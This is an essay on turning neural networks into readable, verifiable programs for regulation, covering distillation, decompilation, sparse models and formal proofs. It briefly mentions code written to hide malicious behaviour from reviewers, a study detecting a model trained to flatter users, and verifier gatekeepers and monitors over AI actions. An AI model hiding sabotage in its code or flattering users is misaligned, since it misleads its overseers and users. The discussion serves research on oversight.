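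One reason is that the teacher's strategy can be too complicated for a small tree to copy. In one task, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake full of holes. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible strategy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the direct tree 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's few final decisions to copy the teacher's moves there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never reached that side. It fell into holes on the left because the tree had no final decisions left for avoiding them.

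*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this the imitation gap, because the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best black box. This fits the idea of the Rashomon set, in which very different models can perform about equally well.

Vos and Verwer's direct search needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome, while VIPER needs only a teacher and a simulator. VIPER also did clearly better at noughts and crosses, where the direct search ran out of time. Xiong and colleagues developed a faster search, but when each method had an hour, its basic version beat Vos and Verwer's on only five of nine larger tasks.

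Marton and colleagues avoid the need for a complete description by training a tree directly through trial and error, as engineers train a network. On the spacecraft task, their tree scored −57, compared with −169 for VIPER's best tree and 241 for a network. Copying did about as well as direct training on several easier tasks. None of their small trees could land the spacecraft reliably, though Ringer and Tokic's much larger copy scored 233 on a version of the same task. Copying seems to work best with large trees, but a law that requires readable programs would require small ones.

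A bank with a million old loans would naturally fit the tree directly to repayment records. Copying is more attractive for a bank with only a few hundred loans if the model it copies has learned from far more data, as a tabular foundation model has. The bank can also try both methods and compare the trees on loans left out of the fitting. A law that required distillation would sometimes force banks to use the worse tree, whereas Rudin's rule allows either method.

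### Inherited bias

A simple model that closely copies a complex one will usually copy its biases too. Suppose the network refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B. A decision tree with 98% fidelity gives a different decision from the network for 40 of these 2,000 people. Each different decision can narrow the gap of 300 refusals by at most one, so the tree must refuse at least 260 more people from group B than from group A. If the gap is unjustified, a regulator that requires very high fidelity forces the bank to keep most of it.

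Removing a suspicious input doesn't necessarily help. If the network penalises people who moved recently and the bank leaves time at address out of the tree, the algorithm will favour any other characteristics that help reproduce the same refusals. The age of an applicant's oldest account might partly substitute for time at address, and the tree would then look less suspicious than the network while treating people in much the same way.

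A tree fitted directly to repayment records can be biased too, because the bank has records only for people it accepted. If the bank fills this gap by adding 5,000 refused applicants labelled with the network's predictions, the tree is trained on those predictions as if they were facts, even though nobody knows how many of the applicants would have repaid. Adding more refused applicants makes the tree a more faithful copy of the network but gives no new evidence about whether the bank was right to refuse them.

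In the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues' tree kept the pole from falling but didn't bring it steadily to rest, a fault it inherited from the network it copied. They got a stable tree only by switching to a different teacher, a conventionally engineered controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability. A bank has no teacher that is guaranteed to be fair. It could edit the tree directly and test the result on past applicants from both groups, but to learn whether the refusals were justified, it would have to lend to some of the people its models turn down.

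## Translating a trained network into code

A student model trained to copy a network learns only from the network's answers, so it may fail on inputs that nobody tried. Suppose a network has learned to add, and a student copies its answers to 50,000 sums of numbers below 1,000. The student may get all of those right and still get 48,217 + 9,926 wrong. If engineers instead look inside the network and find that it adds the digits column by column and carries the one, they have good reason to expect correct answers for numbers of any length.

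Decompilation tries to extract a program that describes what a trained network does. If the description is accurate, the program should also predict the network's behavior on inputs no one has tested. Researchers have extracted such programs from small networks that do exact tasks, such as sorting a list. They are much further from doing so for networks trained on messy data, and further still for language models.

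### From a recurrent network to Python

The method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, called MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry internal numbers forward. MIPS has four steps:

1. Train the smallest network that does the task perfectly. The software tries different sizes, each from five random starting points, and accepts a network only if it gets every answer right in a test of 65,536 examples.
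2. Simplify the weights. The software switches to an equivalent set in which the internal numbers affect one another as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Replace the internal numbers with whole numbers or bits.
4. Find the shortest formula for each update, and put the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

Step 3 relies on the tendency of a network's internal numbers to bunch at evenly spaced points when the inputs are whole numbers. If one of them takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the software can write the values as 0.2 + 1.5k, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. In effect, the network has been storing the whole number k. Written this way, the network is a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each input.

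Binary addition needs only four states, because the network has to keep just two bits, the digit to write down and the carry. At each column it adds the two digits and the old carry:

| Total | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS recovered this method from a network trained only on examples of sums. Michaud and colleagues then used a proof-checking tool to show that the Python program adds any two binary numbers correctly, however long they are. The proof does not cover the network, which calculates with decimals and could build up small errors over a long enough sum, so the program may be more reliable than the network.

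MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, got up to three attempts at writing a program from examples of each task. It solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved, so together they solved 43. The comparison is out of date, because language models now write far better code. But MIPS had no human-written code to draw on, so its programs must have come from the networks.

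The 62 tasks also suited the method, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Even so, MIPS failed on nearly half of the 62. In some cases the table of states had a few wrong entries, so no exact formula fitted it, although a person could see what the formula should be. In others, such as finding which value fills most of a list, the network stored a continuous quantity and had no separate states. A network that predicts loan defaults would probably have both problems, because its inputs include continuous quantities such as utilisation and no network can predict every borrower correctly.

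### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues worked on transformers, which depend on attention. At each position in a text, an attention head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the information at those positions and passes the result on.

A trained transformer can be translated into a version of RASP, a programming language whose instructions match a transformer's operations. `select` computes the relevance scores, and `aggregate` takes the weighted average. An element-wise operation transforms the information at each position separately, and `project` gives each possible next symbol a score.

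The exact translation is huge because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable can bypass the heads or go through any of the four, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The element-wise operations then double it. That makes 20 variables after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Each head in the fourth layer needs a line for every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it, so the four heads need 16 million lines. The full translation of one such network had 16,201,616 lines. By the same arithmetic, a fifth layer would bring the total to more than 1.6 billion lines.

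The software then prunes the network's connections. It attaches an adjustable switch to each one, and turning a connection off replaces the information it carries with a constant. Training pushes the switches towards off but penalises any change in the network's answers, so the connections that survive are mostly the ones that affect those answers. The software first switches off large groups of connections, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining grids of numbers with named operations, such as "find the same symbol".

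The network with 16,201,616 lines had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, three lines were left, which in slightly simplified form are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that there are no relevance scores, so every position gets the same weight. For the string "b a b c b a", averaging the six symbols gives shares of 3/6 for b, 2/6 for a and 1/6 for c. The second line uses each letter's share as its score for being the answer. The third turns the scores into probabilities, and b gets the highest. A smaller network for the same task, whose exact translation had only 56 lines, gave the same three-line program.

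Nothing in those lines depends on the length of the string, which explains why the network also worked on strings much longer than any it was trained on.

The program for copying a string without repeated characters is more useful to an inspector. At each position, it records the preceding character. After writing k, it finds the position whose preceding character was k and writes the character there. A reader can see that the program should fail if k appears twice, because two positions would then match. Tests on strings without repeats would never reveal this.

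### Which networks have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some tasks were algorithms, such as sorting. Others involved formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets no more than four deep. For each task, they kept the network that coped best with long inputs:

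| Kind of task | Did the network cope with longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Addition was one of the failures. MIPS had extracted a perfect adder from a recurrent network, but the best transformer got only half its sums right, even at the lengths it had trained on, so it had not learned an adder that could be extracted.

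Other failures are more worrying for a mandate. Two of the networks that copied strings were perfect on up to 50 symbols, but on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, one was right 99% of the time and the other never. Huang and colleagues could turn only the first into a short program. They think that networks like the second rely on tangled shortcuts and have no short program to find, so they don't count it as a failure of their method. If they are right, an inspector could treat a failed extraction as a warning about the network. But the developer of the second network would have had no way to comply with the law, despite perfect results on every string of ordinary length.

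The experiments also tested whether an extracted program still matches its network on untested inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on short inputs, they could extract programs from three of the six. Those programs stopped matching the networks on longer inputs, where parts of the network that had made little difference began to matter. The exact translation holds for every input if its assumptions hold, but pruning removes whatever made no difference on the tested inputs. A pruned program is therefore better evidence of how the network reaches its answers than a copied decision tree is, but it still needs testing on the kinds of input the network will receive.

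Huang and colleagues chose their 90% threshold for a faithful program by common sense. It is stricter than it sounds, because the program has to match at every position of the output. The average across their networks was 95%. The software found named operations for only about a third of the `select` and `project` instructions and a fifth of the element-wise ones, so in many of the programs people had to work out what the remaining instructions meant from heat maps of numbers.

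They doubt that a whole language model has a simple program of this kind, because its training text is so varied and includes grammar and facts about the world. But they think a language model may contain short programs for particular jobs. For example, other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that work like the copying program.

### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could also restrict a network before training to make it easier to translate afterwards. In 2023 Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen introduced Transformer Programs, transformers whose internal variables can take only a limited set of values. They keep each attention head's output separate, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the outputs together. After training, software can convert the network directly into Python. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a similar design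 called the Discrete Transformer.

These methods avoid the difficult search through an existing network, but they give up some of the freedom that makes networks powerful. A developer whose network is already in use would also have to start again to use them.

OpenAI tried a milder restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training language models with most of their weights forced to zero so that each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. On simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

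The researchers tested each circuit in two ways. They removed the rest of the model and found that the circuit could still do the task. Then they restored the model and removed only the circuit, and performance collapsed. The second test matters because a network may have several parts that can each do the same job, and an inspector who found only one would not fully understand how the network does it.

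*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But it warns that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

A circuit falls short of an inspectable program because it covers only one behaviour, which somebody has to choose before looking for the circuit. An inspector with clear diagrams of 20 behaviours would know little about the thousands of others. OpenAI has also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between a sparse model's internal numbers and those of an existing ordinary model. If bridges worked well enough, inspectors could use the sparse model to study the one that people use. The sparse model would explain that system without replacing it,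 so it wouldn't satisfy a strict mandate.

### What a certificate covers

A regulator might want proof that an extracted program matches its network. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) offers certificates for language models, including GPT-2 and the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and BlockCert makes a replacement for each one, along with a file that records the test prompts, the errors and a digital fingerprint of the weights. Anyone with the files can rerun the comparison and check the figures.

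But the replacements are no easier to read than the originals. In Andric's experiments, each replacement was a copy of the original weights in a standard format, so it isn't surprising that it behaved almost identically. The certificates also cover only the tested prompts, and one test on GPT-2 used only two prompts.

BlockCert does include a mathematical proof, which a computer has checked, about how errors add up across blocks. If block i and its replacement never differ by more than εᵢ, and block j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of Lⱼ, then the final outputs of a model with n blocks differ by at most

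ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

The theorem is sound, but it needs an εᵢ that holds for every possible input, and the certificates supply only the largest error on the test prompts. Andric says that this is no guarantee for all inputs. Later blocks can also greatly magnify an early error. If each of a model's 20 blocks could double a difference, an error of 0.001 in the first block could grow to about 524 by the end (0.001 × 2¹⁹).

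BlockCert's certificates compare a network with its replacement on only a few prompts. The proof for MIPS's adder covers every possible sum, but it doesn't cover the network. If a law required the program to replace the network, a proof like the adder's would be more useful. A law that let the network keep running would need a guarantee that the two match on all inputs, which neither method provides.

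### One program or several

Suppose two auditors decompile the bank's network separately, and each produces a program that matches the network on 95% of applications. One program deducts points for a short time at the current address, and the other for a recently opened account. If both are acceptable translations, the reason given to a refused applicant depends on which auditor the bank hired.

Models that give the same answers can reach them in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built each algorithm into 100 transformers with different designs and weights. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, and nobody could have told from their accuracy which ones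 sorted and which ones counted.

Ordinary training produces such differences too. A language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". According to earlier studies that Sun and Toneva cite, two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits to do this.

Different networks ought to have different programs, but a single network may also have more than one, which is a problem for decompilation. Sun and Toneva cite research from 2025 showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. To check whether a search method finds the right circuit, they have to use artificial networks whose circuits they already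 know.

The results are fairly stable on easy tasks. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of eight tasks, changing only the random starting point. For finding the most frequent character, the ten networks had seven different circuits after pruning, but all of them led to the same program. Programs varied more on harder tasks, with three from seven networks for copying a string and four from nine for copying it backwards. Huang and colleagues also repeated the pruning on individual networks with different penalties for length. For 10 of 21 networks, every sufficiently faithful run gave the same program. In most of the others, one result was a trimmed version of another, so the auditors would disagree about details more often than about the whole method.

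Such disagreements matter mainly if the network keeps making the decisions. The programs then serve as explanations of the network, and if two are equally faithful, the bank has an obvious interest in filing the more flattering one.

### What AI models can translate

AI models have recently begun to act as decompilers. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could read and write the weights of small networks directly. At Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. In their study, Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

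Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the network's 20,486 weights and the rules of the game. The two models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. One took about four minutes and the other about six to write a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and both ignore the bricks, as the network does. The two models also decompiled some much worse Breakout networks into programs that reproduced every mistake the networks made in the states tested.

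This is far better than a 90% match, but the network was unusually easy to translate. Astra seems to have devised a set of rules and then encoded them in the network's weights, only 815 of which are nonzero. An ordinary trained network for the same game uses nearly all of its weights. Astra and Claude were recovering a program that another AI had put there.

Trained networks proved much harder. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights alone, without running any code. It usually identified where things were on the board but not how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but wrongly described the player as avoiding the action that whacks a mole.

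In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) had similar results when he gave Claude Opus 5.5 image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights. Claude was good at local arithmetic, and worked out from a few stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it reported studying the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle, and Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation from input to output. Instead, it often relied on its knowledge of familiar datasets. It mistook a network that classified satellite photos with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals, and interpreted a feature that responded most strongly to trees as a sign of a frog.

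The size of the network also matters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra, without tools, could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457. Tools helped in a test described in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), where the MIT researchers asked Astra to spot which small language model had learned to flatter its users. It failed all four times from the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models when it could inspect their attention. Ahmed also mentions language models specially trained to read weights, which simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. Their predictions could help check a program written to replace a network, although predicting a network's output is not the same as writing a program that people can follow.

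The ability is also improving quickly. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, a leading model from late 2025 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game-playing networks, regardless of the game. A model from July 2026 identified 28 of 29 correctly. Failures from November 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what will be possible in a year or two, especially since many of the tests didn't allow tools that a real inspector would use.

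By late 2026, researchers had translated into code small recurrent networks and small transformers that do exact tasks, along with networks that AI had written as disguised programs. These studies did not translate a whole language model or an ordinary network that predicts something as uncertain as loan defaults. The bank doesn't need decompilation, because it can fit a scorecard or a small decision tree directly to its loan records. The developer of a language model has no such alternative for most of what the model does.

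## Replacing general-purpose AI with programs that AI writes

A company whose language model answers patients' questions about their symptoms can't replace it with a scorecard, because the job has no short list of inputs and no single outcome to predict. If a mandate covered such general-purpose models, developers would need another source of programs. Tegmark and Omohundro propose having AI write a replacement for the network in ordinary code, along with a proof that the code obeys rules that humans have set.

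### Why ordinary code might be enough

Suppose engineers want a program that translates French into English. They could search through possible Python programs, but changing one character usually breaks a program, so a failed attempt gives them little idea what to try next. A neural network is easier to improve because its output changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can reduce the error a little at a time.

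Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are powerful because they learn well, not because they are unreadable, and this advantage ends when training does. A trained network is only one way of organising a large amount of arithmetic, and they think ordinary software could do the same work about as fast. They therefore don't expect a verified replacement to perform worse.

A program can do whatever a trained network does, since anyone could write out the network's multiplications and additions one by one. But that program would be as hard to understand as the weights. Replacing general-purpose AI with inspectable programs requires programs with enough structure that people can prove things about them, and a network's success at learning a task is no evidence that such a program exists for that task.

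Somebody has to discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires, write a specification, write code that meets it, and prove that it does. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought machine learning had already overtaken humans at discovery for many tasks, since no programmer knows how to write a translation program as good as a trained model. They wanted humans to control the specification, with AI helping to find gaps in it. The hard parts were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort.

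AI could produce the code in two ways. A language model could write what it has learned as code, much as a physicist can write the equation for a falling ball without understanding her own brain. Or a second AI could analyze the network's internals and translate them into code, as MIPS did with a small network that adds numbers.

### Code that carries its own proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is easiest to follow in a tiny example. Suppose a bank asks an AI for a program that sets credit-card limits from an applicant's income and debts, both in whole dollars. The bank's specification is that the limit must never be below 0 or above 5,000. The AI supplies this program, in which the double slash means "divide and round down":

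```
def card_limit(income, debt):
    x = income // 10 - debt
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    if x > 5000:
        return 5000
    return x
```

It also supplies a proof, with one case for each way the program can end:

| Answer | When the program gives it | Why the answer is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x is below 0 | 0 is between 0 and 5,000 |
| 5,000 | x is above 5,000 | 5,000 is between 0 and 5,000 |
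| x | Neither of the above | x is at least 0 and at most 5,000 |

A separate program, the checker, confirms that these cases cover every route through the code and that each conclusion follows from a simple rule. Its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the code or why. If the AI had written 50,000 instead of the second 5,000, the middle case would fail and the checker would reject the proof. The proof covers every possible income and debt, which no amount of testing could do.

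However, a program that gave everybody a limit of 0 would also pass, because the bank's specification rules out forbidden limits but not useless ones.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is easy. If a proof involves 40 yes-or-no choices, the AI may have to search about 1.1 trillion combinations. If it can split the proof into two halves of 20 choices each, it has only about 2 million to search. The checker just follows the choices the AI made. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Because a person can read all of it, the two would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

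In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a numerical limit on its risk, just as drug companies can't sell medicines without figures for side effects.

### Trusting the program but not its author

Tegmark and Omohundro raise a problem with their own plan. Humans are the only species that can turn much of what they know into explicit instructions, so an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence to do the same. If so, developers would have to build the dangerous system before its safe replacement, and by then it might be too late.

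The 2023 post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* proposes having language models write readable programs. Its author hopes people could trust such a program without trusting the model that wrote it, just as they can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. For example, a language model could write a medical expert system, a program built from explicit rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, send her to hospital". Doctors would use the expert system instead of the language model. An inspector might then be able to confirm that no possible input makes the expert system recommend homeopathy, which nobody could confirm for the language model.

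Some readers of the post objected that intelligence may be too messy for this. One argued that interesting tasks have many exceptions, and that a pile of special rules would be no more reliable than a trained model. The post's author answered that if no readable program can do a job, nobody will fully decompile a network that does it either. That seems right, and if so, writing a new program is at least as promising as translating an existing network. But both may be impossible, so the argument doesn't help a regulator.

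Segerie and Gédéon (2024), of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, proposed a more gradual version in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*. A language model would start with a simple program and suggest one change at a time, and reviewers would accept or reject each change, as software teams already do. They want readable code rather than proofs, which they consider far harder to produce. They would allow small neural networks inside the program at first, and would confine the powerful AI that writes the code to a laboratory. They admit that their plan depends on companies not releasing such AIs directly, and that this restraint seems unlikely to last.

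Proponents' best precedent is the chess program Stockfish. Over ten major versions, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. The later version would take about 99% of the points in a match against the earlier one, so a program can get much better without getting longer. But Stockfish's developers could test every change by playing more games, and medical advice has no comparable test. The developers also began using a neural network in 2020.

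Segerie and Gédéon tried the method on photographs of flowers, mostly daisies. They trained separate tiny networks to recognise petals, central disks, leaves and stems, and then combined them. The combined system was right about 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary network, on a test where guessing would get 50%. The parts were easier to work with, because the researchers could see when the disk detector was at fault and could swap one petal detector for another without a noticeable loss. But the parts were still networks, and the researchers had to sort the training images by hand because AI did it too unreliably.

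One reader of *Constructability* asked for a demonstration with text, perhaps replacing a small model that writes children's stories. Another pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. If malicious code can look like an honest mistake, reviewers of AI-written code have to catch every mistake to be sure of catching the malicious ones, and they may not manage that.

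### Four billion lines

Segerie and Gédéon roughly estimate how long a program with human-level knowledge would be. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as they give for Apple's macOS.

An estimate based on language models is much larger. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on artificial facts in a standard form, such as a country, the word "capital" and a city, and measured how many the models could store. The limit was about 2 bits per weight. Tegmark puts a large language model at roughly a trillion weights. If all of them were full, the model would hold

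1,000,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 = 250 billion bytes

or 250 gigabytes. A line of 60 characters takes up 60 bytes, so this would fill more than 4 billion lines. Someone who read a line every second without sleeping would need about 130 years.

The figure of 2 bits has held up reasonably well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits, which would mean 7.5 billion lines. The calculation also assumes that text is as compact as a compressed file. Readable code is much less compact because it repeats words and uses meaningful names, so a legible version would be longer still. But a model may not use all its capacity, which would make the program shorter. A program for one job could also leave out most of the information the model stores. For example, a program that advises patients wouldn't need the casts of old films.

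Tegmark responds to the size problem by arguing that most of the weights store facts. If engineers moved the facts into a database, they would only need to prove things about the much smaller algorithm. This is plausible for facts such as capitals and birthdays. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise everything in Wikidata. Wikidata is a public database that people can already search and correct one entry at a time.

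There is some evidence that a language model's reasoning can be separated from its store of facts. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) gave ordinary language models relevant knowledge along with science questions. They outperformed models that had extra training in reasoning but no such help by at least 10%. The reasoning models also improved when given the same help. However, the knowledge came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so it still had to be selected from a very large store. *HRM-Text* (2026) presents a compact model that did well on mathematics problems without memorising as many facts as usual. The model doesn't yet look anything up, and its developers describe the separation as partial.

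Systems that look up facts still use a neural network. In *Evolve* (2026), a model with 2 to 7 billion weights handles language and logic, while an outside store holds the facts. One setting instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training and support every claim with a stored passage. Its designers didn't let the model decide when to consult the store, because small models are bad at detecting gaps in their training. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also stores new facts outside the model, but the original model keeps everything it had learned.

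Applying the same 2 bits per weight to the model in *Evolve* gives between 8 and 29 million lines. This estimate is shaky because the 2-bit figure was for facts, not skill with language, but it suggests a program the size of a large piece of commercial software. Programmers maintain software that big, though no one person reads all of it. The harder problem is that nobody has shown how to write language skills as code whose parts mean something to a reader. It also isn't always clear what counts as a fact. "Chest pain after a long flight may mean a blood clot in the lung" could be a database entry, but a program also has to determine when to apply it, and what to do when the patient mentions that she pulled a muscle.

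### What would the proof have to prove?

A bank can state precisely what it wants from a lending program. For example, it could require that between 88% and 92% of the borrowers given a 90% chance of repaying within three years actually do so. Anyone can check this after three years. But as with a distilled decision tree, a proof can cover only the code's behavior, so it can't show in advance that borrowers will repay at that rate.

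"Give good medical advice" isn't a precise rule. Good advice depends on what the patient forgot to mention, how much risk she will accept, and sometimes on questions that good doctors disagree about. The company could substitute narrower rules, such as a maximum daily dose of paracetamol. That works if the program outputs a drug and a number of milligrams, but free-text advice such as "take two tablets whenever it hurts" could exceed the limit without stating a daily dose.

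The homeopathy example seems easy for a similar reason. If an expert system chooses from a list of 500 recommendations, the inspector can read the list and see that none is homeopathic. Limiting the system to that list makes the proof possible, but it also makes the system much less flexible than a chatbot.

Even in engineering, specifications tend to cover only parts of a task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by taking five measurements and choosing one of five messages for the pilot. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties the network should satisfy. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. This is a good rule, but nine such rules don't fully define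 safe flying.

A more general property is robustness, which means that a small change in the input x should cause only a small change in the output f(x):

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x′ is the altered input, the double bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small limits that somebody chooses. This condition makes sense for a photograph in which a few pixels change, but much less for text, since adding "not" to "I am allergic to penicillin" should change the advice completely.

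Cordeiro and colleagues also note that a network only has to behave well on inputs it will meet in use, and that engineers usually have no mathematical definition of those inputs. They often use small regions around the training examples instead. The specification can also be hard to read. In the standard format for these tools, that one-line rule takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. This is a problem for a plan meant to keep humans in charge of the specification.

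### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the plan further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach uses a verifier to check whether an AI's output meets a safety specification, according to a mathematical model of the world. Omohundro has since described the verifier as a gatekeeper that would block any action by a complicated network unless the network attached a valid proof. This is easier than replacing the network, but it wouldn't satisfy a strict distillation mandate, because the network would still make the decisions.

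Critics mainly doubt the model of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

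The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to require a proof of safety before making anything. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers simulated only 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

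Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without giving the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggests blocking every sequence that might encode a protein that helps the virus enter a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler rule, under which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make nothing else.

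These answers narrow the question. The approved list is easy to enforce, but all the knowledge about safety comes from the board. This may still be a good choice for a DNA machine, where a refusal does little harm compared with a pandemic. It would be a poor choice for a doctor's assistant, which would refuse every unfamiliar question.

Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 proposal allows a specification to include probabilities, so developers could aim to prove that the risk is below some limit. The correction is fair, though the limit is only as reliable as the model behind it. Ammann would add a monitor that detects when events depart from the model and switches to a more cautious system. One critic replied that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor, and called the programme "vaporware". Others thought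 this unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann, a leading proponent of the approach, doesn't consider it promising for them, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for areas that people understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. So she doesn't expect proofs to cover chatbots, which are the hardest systems to replace with readable programs.

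### What AI could do by late 2026

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. AI has become much better at writing programs. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years of work. They also quote a forecast that by 2030 the developer of a leading model could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work. If that is even roughly right, a shortage of programmers won't prevent readable AI for long. But the programmers, human or AI, would still need to know exactly what to build.

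In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues tested how well AI can meet a precise specification. A language model wrote the weights of 15 small networks directly from plain-English instructions, without any training. The researchers proved that 12 of the networks give the right answer for every input in a stated range. One checks the final digit of a 16-digit card number, and they didn't have to try all 10 quadrillion numbers because its internal totals can reach only 145 different states. A network that works out the day of the week was wrong by one day for every date until someone corrected a single number.

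They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 another 30 specifications, with random details so that it couldn't have seen the answers before. It got 25 exactly right at the first attempt, and the other five, which calculated tax, were never more than 11 cents out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an ordinary program would be simpler than a network for a rule that stands alone. Still, the results show that an AI can produce something people can check completely, even if nobody fully understands the AI itself.

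But these tasks all began with an exact rule. Of the three original networks without a proof of exactness, one calculated tax to within $1.90. The other two had to interpret noisy data, so no program could always be right, and the researchers could only measure how close each network came to the best possible performance. Even with better proofs, a lending program can't always be right either, and researchers could only measure it in the same way.

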